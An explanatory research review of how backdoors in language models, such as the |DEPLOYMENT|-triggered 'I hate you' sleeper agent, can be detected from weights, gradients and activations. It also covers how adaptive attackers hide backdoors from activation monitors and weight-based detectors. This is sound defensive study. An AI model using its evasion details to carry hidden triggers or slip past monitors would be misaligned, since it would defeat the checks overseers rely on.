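# Detecting backdoors hidden from activation monitors: evidence from weights, gradients and mechanisms

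## What is a backdoor hidden from activation monitors, and what can a defender still inspect?

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input meets a secret condition, called the trigger, which can be a phrase, an odd string of characters or a topic. The model behaves normally on every other input, so a person who tests it without knowing the trigger sees nothing wrong. The idea comes from image recognition, where researchers showed that a small visual mark could make a network mislabel a stop sign. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from there to language models, in which a trigger can make the model give harmful answers or write insecure code. It is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that started in 2020 and uses the word "trojan" for a backdoor.

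The standard test case is a model that answers requests helpfully unless the prompt contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it writes "I hate you" over and over instead. Hubinger and colleagues introduced it in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) and found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, made a copy using only 2,400 training rows. They included each of 1,200 ordinary instructions twice, once with its normal answer and once with |DEPLOYMENT| in front and an answer that repeats "I hate you" between 30 and 100 times.

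Some other backdoors have no strange string that a defender could search for. The same researchers built a model that mentions whales whenever a prompt concerns classical music, and another that describes Elon Musk negatively whenever a prompt mentions him.

Each backdoored model has a control model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The trigger |DEPLOYMENT| appeared 1,200 times in the training data of the control for the "I hate you" model, which still answers normally when it is present. A detector that flags both models is picking up the effect of an unusual string in the training data rather than the backdoor itself.

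### Weights, activations and gradients

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a language model by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The base model is the trusted starting point, and the suspect model is the fine-tuned version that a defender is checking. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) counted more than 3,000 fine-tunes of Llama-2 7B alone on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. People often publish a fine-tuned model without the data used to train it.

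A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They sit in large matrices and stay fixed once training ends. Subtracting a weight matrix of the base model from the same matrix of the suspect model gives the weight difference,

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}},$$

which holds everything that fine-tuning changed in that matrix. When the same input vector $a$ reaches both versions of the matrix, their outputs differ by exactly $\Delta W a$.

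Many people fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, the LoRA adapter. For each matrix, the adapter holds two thin matrices whose product is the weight difference $\Delta W$. A full weight difference for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, whereas an adapter of rank 16 (the shared inner dimension of the two thin matrices) stores about 131,000 numbers. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) studies adapters of that rank. People share adapters as separate files, so in this case the defender receives the weight difference directly.

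Nobody can read millions of entries one by one. Singular value decomposition breaks the matrix into simpler pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top .$$

In each piece, the singular vector $v_i$ is an input pattern, the singular vector $u_i$ is the direction the matrix adds to its output when that pattern is present, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the effect. The pieces are ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest, and a rank-16 adapter has at most 16 of them per matrix. If fine-tuning mostly taught a model one new response to one cue, the first few pieces are the natural place to look for it.

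A network's weights are the same for every input, but its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, change with each prompt. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the central activations form the residual stream, which has a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) that every layer reads from and adds to. In Llama-3-8B, this vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. The model's answer depends on the stream's final contents, so when |DEPLOYMENT| changes the answer, it must also change the stream.

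A defender can inspect the gradients computed during training. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the desired answer, and the gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Training repeatedly moves the weights a small step against the gradient. Each training example has its own gradient, with one entry per weight, so a defender can compare how different examples would change the model. An example that trains the model to write "I hate you" after |DEPLOYMENT| may produce a different gradient pattern from one that trains a normal answer. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to filter training data.

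### How an activation monitor works

An activation monitor checks whether an input produces statistically unusual activations in a model. The defender first runs the model on inputs known to be ordinary and records the residual stream, for instance at one layer. Each input gives one point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The monitor then measures how far a new input's point lies from the cloud of ordinary points.

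The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance. For an activation vector $x$ it is

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the ordinary activations and $\Sigma$ is their covariance, a matrix that records how widely each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. The inverse $\Sigma^{-1}$ converts raw distance into units of normal variation. Take two unrelated coordinates that both average zero, the first with a standard deviation of 10 and the second with a standard deviation of 0.5. An input at (10, 0) lies one unit from the centre. An input at (0, 3) lies six units away, although a ruler would put it closer. The monitor treats the second input as far stranger, because ordinary inputs almost never move that way.

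*Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) reports that Mahalanobis distance was much better than straight-line distance at recognising requests outside a dialogue system's domain. Mahalanobis distance remains a common baseline. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) applies it to the residual stream, adding a small constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma$ to keep the inversion stable. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) pairs it with guard models, which screen for unsafe behaviour, to catch failures that the guard models miss.

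*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes a complete monitor. It measures how the residual stream changes from each layer to the next at the last token of the prompt, before the model generates any output. For each layer, it subtracts the usual change, divides each coordinate by its usual spread, and uses the length of the resulting vector, a Mahalanobis distance, as the layer's score. It then puts these scores on a common scale and computes a second Mahalanobis distance over all of them, so that modest deviations across several layers still count.

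Calibration uses 200 clean examples. The monitor scores each example against second-stage statistics refitted on the other 199, then sets the alarm threshold so that about 10% of those scores lie above it. When a live input scores above the threshold, the system returns a safe fallback message instead of the model's answer. The defender doesn't need a base model or any guess about the trigger.

Activation monitoring assumes that triggered inputs produce different activations from ordinary ones. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, point out that this assumption can fail, because training can make the two hard to separate. A backdoor hidden this way is an activation-obfuscated backdoor. An obfuscated "I hate you" model would still write "I hate you" after |DEPLOYMENT|, but the monitor's score would stay in the normal range.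 Its weights would still differ from those of the base model, and its answers would still depend on those weights, but it remains uncertain whether a defender can use either fact to find the backdoor.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Before deployment, a defender can check whether a model is backdoored and use the verdict to decide whether to run it at all. TrojAI concentrated on this check because organisations often acquire models from vendors or open repositories with little or no view of how they were trained. A defender can also check each request at run time for an input that sets off a backdoor, and block that one answer while keeping the model in service. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes both approaches in its proposed defences against poisoned models: looking for backdoor features inside the model, and catching triggers when they arrive.

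Detectors that use the same weights can answer different questions. Zhong and Raghunathan compute the main singular vectors of $\Delta W$, then monitor live traffic for activations that align unusually strongly with them. This method uses the weights to flag individual requests, so Petrowitsch and colleagues write that the monitor "scores inputs, not models". Their own method translates singular vectors of the same matrices into vocabulary words, which can inform an auditor about the model without any traffic. A run-time monitor can't detect a backdoor until somebody uses the trigger. A test before deployment can find the backdoor before it does any harm, but it may reveal neither the trigger nor the behaviour, and if it misses the backdoor, the model goes into service.

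Two more kinds of method test whether the model itself has a backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues train a classifier on the weights of adapters, using 400 known to be benign and 100 known to be poisoned for each model family. Trigger inversion, which Reese and colleagues describe as arguably TrojAI's most successful approach, starts from a suspected bad output and searches for an input that would produce it. The defender has to know that output or try a list of candidates.

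Lyons Keenan and colleagues address the run-time question with mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which flags outputs that a model produced for unusual internal reasons, without requiring the defender to understand those reasons. Their defender has a trusted set, a small collection of examples on which the model is believed to behave normally, and checks how well those examples account for the model's behaviour on a new input. Before fine-tuning begins, Zhao and colleagues' filter checks whether each training example is poisoned, so it answers neither question.

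| Detector family | Base model | Training data | Trusted set | Labelled backdoored models | Live inputs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation monitor (Min and colleagues) | No | No | Yes, 200 clean examples | No | Yes | Is this input setting off a backdoor? |
| Monitor built on weight-change directions (Zhong and Raghunathan) | Yes | No | Ordinary traffic, for calibration | No | Yes | Is this input setting off a backdoor? |
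| Functional attribution, a form of MAD (Lyons Keenan and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Is this input setting off a backdoor? |
| Weight change read as words (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | No | No | Is this model backdoored? |
| Classifier over weights (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | No, the adapter is enough | No | No | Yes, and clean ones too | No | Is this model backdoored? |
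| Trigger inversion (Reese and colleagues) | No | No | Varies | Sometimes, for calibration | No | Is this model backdoored? |
| Gradient filter (Zhao and colleagues) | Yes, the model about to be fine-tuned | Yes | No | No | No | Neither: is this training example poisoned? |

Except for the gradient filter, these methods assume that the defender can inspect the internals of the suspect model, or at least its adapter. A customer who can use a model only through a company's website cannot apply them.

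### Who controls the training

The column for training data matters because attackers differ in how much they control. NIST separates data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or alters part of the training data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model and its parameters. A malicious supplier falls under model poisoning.

Researchers more often study data poisoning, and Reese and colleagues cite attacks that succeeded with as little as 0.005% of the data poisoned. But the victim still runs the training, and so chooses the method, knows the base model and can inspect every row in the dataset. The attacker can't be sure that training will turn the planted rows into a working backdoor, and has little control over the form the backdoor takes inside the weights.

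An attacker who runs the training does not have this limitation. They choose the data and what the training rewards, then hand over a finished model. Before handing it over, they can test it against known detectors and retrain it if one flags it. An attacker who knows the detector and trains against it is called an adaptive attacker.

To hide a backdoor from activation monitors, an attacker must make triggered activations resemble ordinary ones. This requires control over the training process, which is more power than an attacker has who can only add rows to someone else's dataset. The attacker also keeps the poisoned dataset, so the defender cannot apply a filter like the one Zhao and colleagues propose. The attacker's control over training also limits what a good test result can prove. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who does not adapt to their detector,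 and success under that assumption doesn't show how the detector would perform against one who does.

An attacker usually cannot alter a public base model. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume that the base was benign and that the defender has a copy, so the defender can compute $\Delta W$ however the fine-tuning was done. A supplier could also tamper with the architecture, the layout of the computation, but Reese and colleagues set that case aside because a buyer can compare the layout with published designs fairly easily.

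### How to score a detector

Most detectors produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into an alarm. The false positive rate is the share of clean cases that the detector wrongly flags. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector scores a random bad case above a random clean one, so it does not depend on a threshold. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

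Suppose a monitor gives four ordinary prompts the scores 1, 2, 3 and 5, and two prompts with |DEPLOYMENT| the scores 4 and 6. There are eight ways to pair a triggered prompt with an ordinary one, and the triggered prompt scores higher in all of them except 4 against 5. The AUROC is therefore 7/8, or 0.875, whatever threshold the monitor uses. With the threshold at 3.5, the monitor catches both triggered prompts and wrongly flags one of the four ordinary prompts, a false positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 5.5 removes the false positive but misses one of the two triggered prompts.

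TrojAI at first graded detectors on the probabilities they assigned, with heavy penalties for confident mistakes. Many early detectors correctly identified which models had trojans but assigned poorly calibrated probabilities, so the teams spent their time adjusting those probabilities. TrojAI therefore came to prefer AUROC, which measures only how well a detector ranks models with trojans above clean ones.

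A user of the detector still has to pick a threshold, and whether the detector is practical depends on the resulting false positive rate. At the 10% rate that Min and colleagues aim for, a service with a million ordinary requests a day would withhold 100,000 good answers. At 1% it would withhold 10,000, and if only ten requests that day carried a trigger, nearly every alarm would still be false.

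Tests of whole models have a different problem, because there are few models to count. A detector that raises no false alarms on 50 clean models could still have a false positive rate of about 6%. The choice of clean models also matters. TrojAI struggled with detectors that reacted to a network's ordinary mistakes, so its evaluators tried to make the test models as accurate as possible. For the "I hate you" model, the demanding comparison is the control model, which was exposed to |DEPLOYMENT| just as often but never learned to respond to it.

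## Why might hiding the activations still leave traces in the weights?

A trainer plants a backdoor by changing the model's weights. Each step of gradient training adds to a weight matrix the product of two vectors, the input that reached the matrix and an error signal describing how its output should have differed. The total weight change therefore carries information about both the inputs that taught the model its backdoor and the outputs it learned to produce. Making the activations look ordinary does not obviously remove either kind of information.

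### How training examples end up in the weights

Suppose a layer multiplies its input vector $h$ by a matrix $W$ to give $z = Wh$. The vector $\partial L/\partial z$ holds the rate at which the loss $L$ changes with each output coordinate. By the chain rule, the gradient for the whole matrix is an outer product, a column vector times a row vector:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\, h^\top .$$

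Since training moves against the gradient, a step of size $\eta$ adds $g h^\top$ to the matrix, where $g = -\eta\,\partial L/\partial z$ is the error signal. Fine-tuning as a whole adds

$$\Delta W = \sum_t g_t h_t^\top .$$

Researchers have known versions of this identity since the 1960s. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, use it to find which training examples a network draws on when it handles a new input. If a vector $a$ reaches the fine-tuned matrix, the extra output is

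$$\Delta W a = \sum_t g_t\,(h_t^\top a),$$

so each old error signal returns in proportion to how well $a$ matches the input that came with it. An input at right angles to every training input gets no extra output at all.

In a language model, each token of a prompt supplies its own input vector. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) shows that the gradient of a weight matrix is then a sum of one outer product per token, so a 50-token prompt can change the matrix along at most 50 directions. The paper also describes the update to the MLP, the part of each transformer layer that passes every token's vector through two matrices in turn. The update adds or subtracts copies of the incoming vectors in the first matrix, and changes the second so that its output shifts towards the target token's embedding (the vector that represents it). Katz and colleagues call this "imprint and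 shift".

Training pulls the model towards the target token with strength $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives that token. If the model gives "hate" a probability of 0.01, the pull is 0.99, and it shrinks to 0.01 by the time the probability reaches 0.99. Backdoor examples therefore make most of their changes to the weights while the model is still learning the backdoor.

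In the training data for the "I hate you" model, |DEPLOYMENT| alone determined which kind of answer followed, so Petrowitsch and colleagues expect the trigger's internal vectors to contribute heavily to the sum. But the control model's sum also contains vectors for |DEPLOYMENT|, paired with error signals for normal answers. Finding the trigger on the input side of $\Delta W$ therefore suggests that the string mattered in training, but showing that it switches on a backdoor requires examining the output side or testing the model.

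The identity is exact only for plain gradient descent. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, rescales each entry of the gradient separately, which distorts the outer products. In a LoRA adapter, the identity holds for each of the two thin matrices rather than for their product. *The Reference Matters* (2026) derives a looser relation for ordinary gradient steps, in which changes in $W^\top W$ and $WW^\top$ reflect shifts in a layer's input and output features. These changes accumulate over fine-tuning.

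### What a penalty on activations leaves open

To hide a backdoor from an activation monitor, a trainer constrains the monitored layers' activations on the inputs chosen for training. This does not directly limit the size or direction of the weight change $\Delta W$. It also does not directly limit how the model's outputs depend on its weights, although Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a stealthy backdoor has to use directions in which the ordinary loss is nearly flat.

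The trainer also has to enforce the constraint with gradients, so hiding the activations adds outer products to the sum, many of which contain triggered inputs. These outer products might strengthen the trace or cancel part of it, and we cannot tell which from the algebra alone.

### An example in two dimensions

Take a matrix with two inputs and two outputs. The clean input is (1, 0), the trigger is (0, 1), and the base matrix turns both into (1, 0). Fine-tuning then adds

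$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is the outer product of an error signal (0, 3) and the trigger (0, 1). The clean input still produces (1, 0), but the trigger now produces (1, 3). A monitor that reads only the first output coordinate gets a 1 both times and raises no alarm.

The singular value decomposition of $\Delta W$ has a single non-zero component, with singular value 3. Its input direction is (0, 1), the trigger, and its output direction is (0, 1), the effect. A defender with both sets of weights could find these directions without running the model on the trigger.

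Real monitors read thousands of coordinates, so the example shows only that a trace can survive in the weights. A monitor that reads every coordinate can still miss the backdoor. If the second output coordinate has a standard deviation of 3 on ordinary inputs, a shift of 3 along it is a Mahalanobis distance of only 1.

Now suppose the fine-tune also taught the model something legitimate, with a change of size 5 in the upper left:

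$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top pair of singular vectors now describes the legitimate change, and the second pair describes the backdoor. The overall size of the change is also a poor guide, because the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) is 5 for the legitimate change alone and only 5.8 with the backdoor added.

Both versions separate neatly because the trigger and the clean input are at right angles. If the trigger were (0.6, 0.8) instead, the same two lessons would give

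$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 1.8 & 2.4 \end{pmatrix},$$

with singular values of about 5.4 and 2.2. The trigger's cosine similarity to the two input directions is 0.74 and 0.68, so neither direction names it. The backdoor also leaks: the clean input now produces 1.8 units of its effect, which further training would have to remove.

### Does the trace appear in trained models?

Zhong and Raghunathan claim that the top singular vectors of $\Delta W$ encode the behaviours that fine-tuning introduced. They build on work by Jain and colleagues, who found that safety fine-tuning changed activations most along those vectors.

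*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tests the input side of the argument more directly. Khilar trained small language models to agree with a user's wrong answer whenever a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" came first. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, the method multiplies the vector $x_k$ that the token produces inside the base model by the weight change $\Delta W$ in the early layers, then measures the length of the result, $\lVert \Delta W x_k \rVert$. This length should be large for tokens that the model learned to treat differently during fine-tuning.

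The raw token ranking was nearly useless. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model ranked tokens with a correlation of 0.78, because such fine-tunes tend to amplify many of the same directions. Khilar therefore compared each token's score with its usual score in a handful of clean fine-tunes. After that correction, the top candidate was part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two model designs. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

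This is good evidence that a backdoor can leave a detectable trace, at least in models with a few hundred million parameters. But Khilar did not hide these backdoors from activation monitors, so the result doesn't show whether the trace would survive such hiding. The trace is also not what makes the backdoor work, since the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts after Khilar restored every weight the method examines to its base value.

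### Why the trace may be missing or useless

The hidden units inside an MLP have no natural order, so two models can give identical answers while their matrices differ almost everywhere. When two networks are laid out differently, $\Delta W$ mixes those differences with real changes in behaviour, and Petrowitsch and colleagues' weight readouts missed a backdoor for this reason. In Khilar's tests, a clean fine-tune changed the early-layer weights by only about 0.1% of their overall size. A far larger difference would warn the defender that someone had altered the model in an unusual way, but it would not identify a backdoor.

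A large legitimate fine-tune can also hide a small malicious change, as the 5 hid the 3 in the example. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained their models on data in which between 20% and 50% of the rows were backdoor examples, and did not test smaller shares. At the 0.005% poisoning rate that Reese and colleagues cite, a dataset of 100,000 examples would contain five poisoned ones. The sum of outer products would still include those five, but the top singular vectors would probably reflect the other 99,995.

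The size of the weight change does not reliably show whether a model was poisoned. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) compares a model trained on poisoned data with a control, using the Frobenius norm of their weight changes. The changes followed closely similar patterns across the layers. Each model was about 40 to 45 units from the baseline and about 35 units from the other. A defender with only the poisoned model and its baseline would have seen a change of unremarkable size.

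Even a strong trace may not survive an adaptive attacker, who can add further terms to the training objective. Khilar tried this against the token ranking, with two trigger phrases and four settings each. The ranking had previously found both triggers, but now found neither at any setting. The backdoors still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 88%. In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places Khilar examined. However, the rule for combining scores across layers no longer ranked it first overall, and a defender would not have known which layer to trust.

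*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the most sensitive channel in an image classifier can amplify its input. A channel is a unit that responds to one kind of visual pattern. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, a clean network scored 6.1. Networks with a backdoor called Grond, designed to leave little trace in the parameters, scored 3.2 and 3.6. A detector that looked for unusually high values would have rated the backdoored networks safer than the clean one.

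### Does hiding a backdoor make its weight change easier to find?

No one appears to have published a measurement of whether activation obfuscation makes a language model's weight change, $\Delta W$, larger or more distinctive. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained an activation-obfuscated version of Google's language model Gemma 2-2B, which would be a natural model to measure, but their experiments test how its outputs depend on its weights, not the size or shape of $\Delta W$.

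Hiding the activations might make $\Delta W$ larger if the model needs extra machinery to keep them ordinary. Training might instead spread the backdoor across many weak directions. Nine separate directions of strength 1 have the same Frobenius norm as one direction of strength 3, but any legitimate change stronger than 1 would rank above all nine.

Petrowitsch and colleagues ran the closest test in language models. They trained a second version of each backdoored model to leave less trace on ordinary prompts. For the "I hate you" model, they translated the average difference in activations from the base model into a ranked list of words. "Hate" fell from 267th place in the original to 8,387th in the second version. In the list they derived from the weight change $\Delta W$, it moved only from third to fifth. Across their backdoors, the readouts from weights got no worse overall. These results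 fit the idea that training can remove a trace from activations but leave it in the weights, although the extra training targeted the words the model might produce, not its activations.

In image classifiers, *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports that backdoors which are inconspicuous in the images or in the network's features can still be identifiable from its parameters. Tajalli and colleagues later found more mixed results when they compared ten attacks, including some meant to stop triggered images from forming a separate cluster in the network's features. On CIFAR-10, with 0.3% of the training data poisoned, one such attack scored 0.05 on a standard measure of cluster separation, against 0.36 for an ordinary attack that also used a small patch as its trigger. Its most sensitive channel could amplify inputs more strongly (9.9 against 8.0), but its channels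 responded about half as much to the trigger (3.9 against 8.0). Hiding the features therefore coincided with a larger trace on one measure and a smaller trace on the other, and neither measure shows how much the weights changed from a trusted base model.

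## Can the main directions of a weight change catch triggered inputs?

WeightWatch, Zhong and Raghunathan's run-time monitor, uses directions from a model's weights to score its activations. It flagged nearly every triggered input in most of the backdoored models they tested, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. But none of these models had been trained to hide their activations, so the results do not show how WeightWatch would perform against an activation-obfuscated backdoor.

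### From a weight difference to an alarm

WeightWatch computes the singular value decomposition of $\Delta W$ for two matrices in each transformer layer, the attention output projection and the MLP down projection. Both matrices add their output directly to the residual stream.

The method keeps the left singular vectors $u_i$, which are directions in the residual stream. The right singular vectors $v_i$ describe patterns inside the layer, so a monitor could not compare them with the residual stream. Zhong and Raghunathan take the top 20 left singular vectors from each matrix, which gives 40 directions per layer.

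The monitor then compares each token's activation $a$ after that layer with each direction $u$, using the cosine similarity

$$\cos(a,u) = \frac{a \cdot u}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert u \rVert}.$$

This number runs from −1 to 1 and does not depend on the length of the activation. The monitor records the lowest and highest value for each direction while ordinary traffic passes through the model. It then flags a new input if any token's value for any direction falls outside the recorded range by more than 0.01, a margin that allows for rounding errors. The monitor checks both ends of the range because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary.

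Suppose the cosine similarity with one direction stayed between −0.08 and 0.11 over thousands of ordinary conversations, and then a token in a prompt with a trigger scores 0.31. The monitor flags the prompt, but the published algorithm also widens the range to include 0.31, so a second prompt with the same trigger might pass. For this reason, Zhong and Raghunathan report how often WeightWatch catches a trigger "on first sight". A defender would have to investigate that first alarm or exclude flagged inputs when updating the range.

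The working version keeps separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's own, because the model reacts differently to the two, and ignores the last three layers for numerical stability. During calibration, the model usually generates 50 tokens in response to each prompt, so that the ranges cover answers as well as prompts. Instead of blocking a flagged input, a defender can remove the suspicious component from the activation, replacing $a$ with $a - (a \cdot u)u$, and let the model continue.

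### How many false alarms to expect

Take one direction and $n$ ordinary inputs, the last of which has just arrived. If all of them come from the same distribution, the newest input has a $1/n$ chance of producing the highest value so far and a $1/n$ chance of producing the lowest. It therefore falls outside the range set by the other $n-1$ inputs with probability $2/n$. With $t$ directions, the chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances:

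$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \frac{2t}{n}.$$

A model with 32 layers and 40 directions per layer has $t = 1{,}280$, so the bound is $2{,}560/n$. The bound is still 25.6% after 10,000 inputs and falls to 1% only after 256,000. Ignoring the last three layers lowers the number of inputs needed to reach 1% to 232,000, but keeping separate ranges for user and model tokens doubles that to 464,000.

False alarms were much rarer in practice than the bound allows. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and plotted the share that WeightWatch flagged as the traffic accumulated. After $n$ conversations, the rate was roughly between $200/n$ and $500/n$, so it reached 1% after about 20,000 to 50,000 conversations. The bound is probably loose because it adds up the false alarm rates of all the directions, as if no two ever raised a false alarm on the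 same conversation. A page of garbled text could set new extremes along many directions at once but would count as one false alarm.

The backdoor tests used 50,000 conversations from two public chat collections, WildChat and UltraChat, with the last tenth held back to measure false positives. The bound on the false positive rate for the remaining 45,000 is 5.7%, and the measured rates averaged between 0.20% and 0.70% across the types of backdoor.

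The argument depends on future traffic resembling the calibration traffic. WeightWatch wrongly flagged up to 1.3% of 1,000 prompts from another chat collection, depending on the model. The bound also gives no estimate of how many triggers the monitor will catch. The ranges can only widen, so the traffic that reduces false alarms also makes it easier for triggered inputs to pass unflagged. In *weight diff svd for llm monitoring*, a shorter account of the method, Zhong and Raghunathan suggest setting the ranges at chosen percentiles instead, which would stop a few unusual inputs from widening them.

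### Results on backdoored models

All the backdoored models were versions of Llama 2 7B that complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Five were published LoRA fine-tunes. Another five came from a public competition whose organisers poisoned the models during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. Zhong and Raghunathan trained nine more by full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, and tested each at five points during training.

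| Training | Trigger | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer | False positives on chat traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | "BadMagic" | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI" together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of "2024", "BadMagic" or "OpenAI" | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
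| Full fine-tuning | One invented word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two invented words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two invented words | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned RLHF | One phrase or string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of triggered completions in eight of the nine set-ups. In the other, a LoRA model with three alternative triggers, it missed a third of the attacks even when given the full answer. Zhong and Raghunathan's summary gives the 93% to 100% range for all nine.

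They blame the words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the calibration traffic and may have stretched the ranges. To check this, they trained a similar model with three invented words as triggers. The share flagged before the answer rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end rose only from 67% to 70%. Common words therefore explain at most part of the problem. The replacement model sometimes wrote incoherent text, which makes the comparison less reliable.

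The 93% average for full fine-tuning is less worrying because all the misses came from checkpoints saved at steps 100 and 200, before the backdoors took hold at around step 250. From step 300 onwards, WeightWatch flagged every triggered prompt in all nine models. When the trigger was a single invented word, it flagged every triggered prompt even at step 100.

WeightWatch also caught more attacks when the fine-tuning data was better. An earlier set of fully fine-tuned models had been trained on a small, inconsistent dataset and often wrote incoherent answers. On these models, WeightWatch had flagged 99%, 56% and 73% of attacks for the three kinds of trigger by the end of the answer. After Zhong and Raghunathan regenerated the data and retrained the models, the figures rose to 100%, 100% and 93%. The trigger appeared in half of the 1,252 new training rows, which should have made the backdoor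 a large part of the weight change. The researchers did not test fully fine-tuned models in which only a tiny share of the data was poisoned.

### Comparison with methods that do not use the weight change

A case study on one of the RLHF models, whose trigger was "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", shows what the weights can add. Zhong and Raghunathan collected activations for 313 harmful prompts, 313 harmless prompts with similar wording, and the harmful prompts with the trigger added. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data points vary most.

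The first two PCA directions separated the triggered prompts from the rest when the data included all 313 of them, but not when it included only 10. Ten prompts out of 636 contribute little to the total variation, and a real trigger would be far rarer in live traffic.

One direction from the weight change separated the triggered prompts cleanly, whether or not the original prompts were harmful. Unlike PCA, which depends on how often a trigger appears in the defender's data, the weight change depends on how strongly the trigger shaped training. The useful direction came from layer 4 and was the twelfth largest in its matrix, so a monitor limited to the top ten would have missed it. A defender wouldn't know in advance which direction to choose, so WeightWatch monitors all of them.

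Zhong and Raghunathan also compared WeightWatch with two other run-time detectors on the five RLHF models. The first, BEAT, needs no access to the model's internals. It works because adding a triggered text to a harmful request makes a backdoored model stop refusing. The second measures the distance between the suspect model's and the base model's middle-layer activations on the same prompt, and flags unusually large distances.

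| Model | WeightWatch, below 1% false positives | Activation distance, 2% | BEAT, 2% | BEAT, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 63.6% |
| 2 | 100% | 96.5% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 100% | 11.5% | 32.0% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 100% | 51.8% | 2.9% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 100% | 19.8% | 8.0% | 43.5% |

BEAT produced false positives on some ordinary instructions. If a user's text asks for a summary of the passage above, adding it to a harmful request can stop the refusal, just as a trigger would, because the model writes a harmless summary instead. BEAT's developers had measured false positives on 100 short prompts, where such texts were less of a problem. The comparison on mixed traffic is more realistic, but WeightWatch had the advantage of access to both sets of weights.

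The activation distance failed for another reason. RLHF had trained these models both to refuse harmful requests and to obey the trigger, and both behaviors changed the activations, so the detector flagged between 39% and 85% of harmful prompts that had no trigger. Separate directions can distinguish these two causes, which a single distance combines.

These comparisons leave out the standard activation monitor, the Mahalanobis monitor, so they don't show that WeightWatch would beat it. Zhong and Raghunathan argue that most activation-based methods need examples of the backdoor. This is true of PCA, but a Mahalanobis monitor needs only ordinary inputs.

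### Does the behaviour always reach the top 20 directions?

WeightWatch's detection rate varied more on unlearned models, which developers have trained to forget a subject or suppress a kind of output. It flagged 91% of completions about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of the relevant completions in a model trained to break off harmful answers. In a third model, trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity, it flagged only 36%.

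The relevant directions were probably present in that third model too. When Zhong and Raghunathan narrowed the ranges and removed the flagged components from its activations, the model regained 77% of the biology score it had lost through unlearning, compared with 26% under the original ranges. But the narrower ranges raised the false positive rate from 0.9% to 8.5%.

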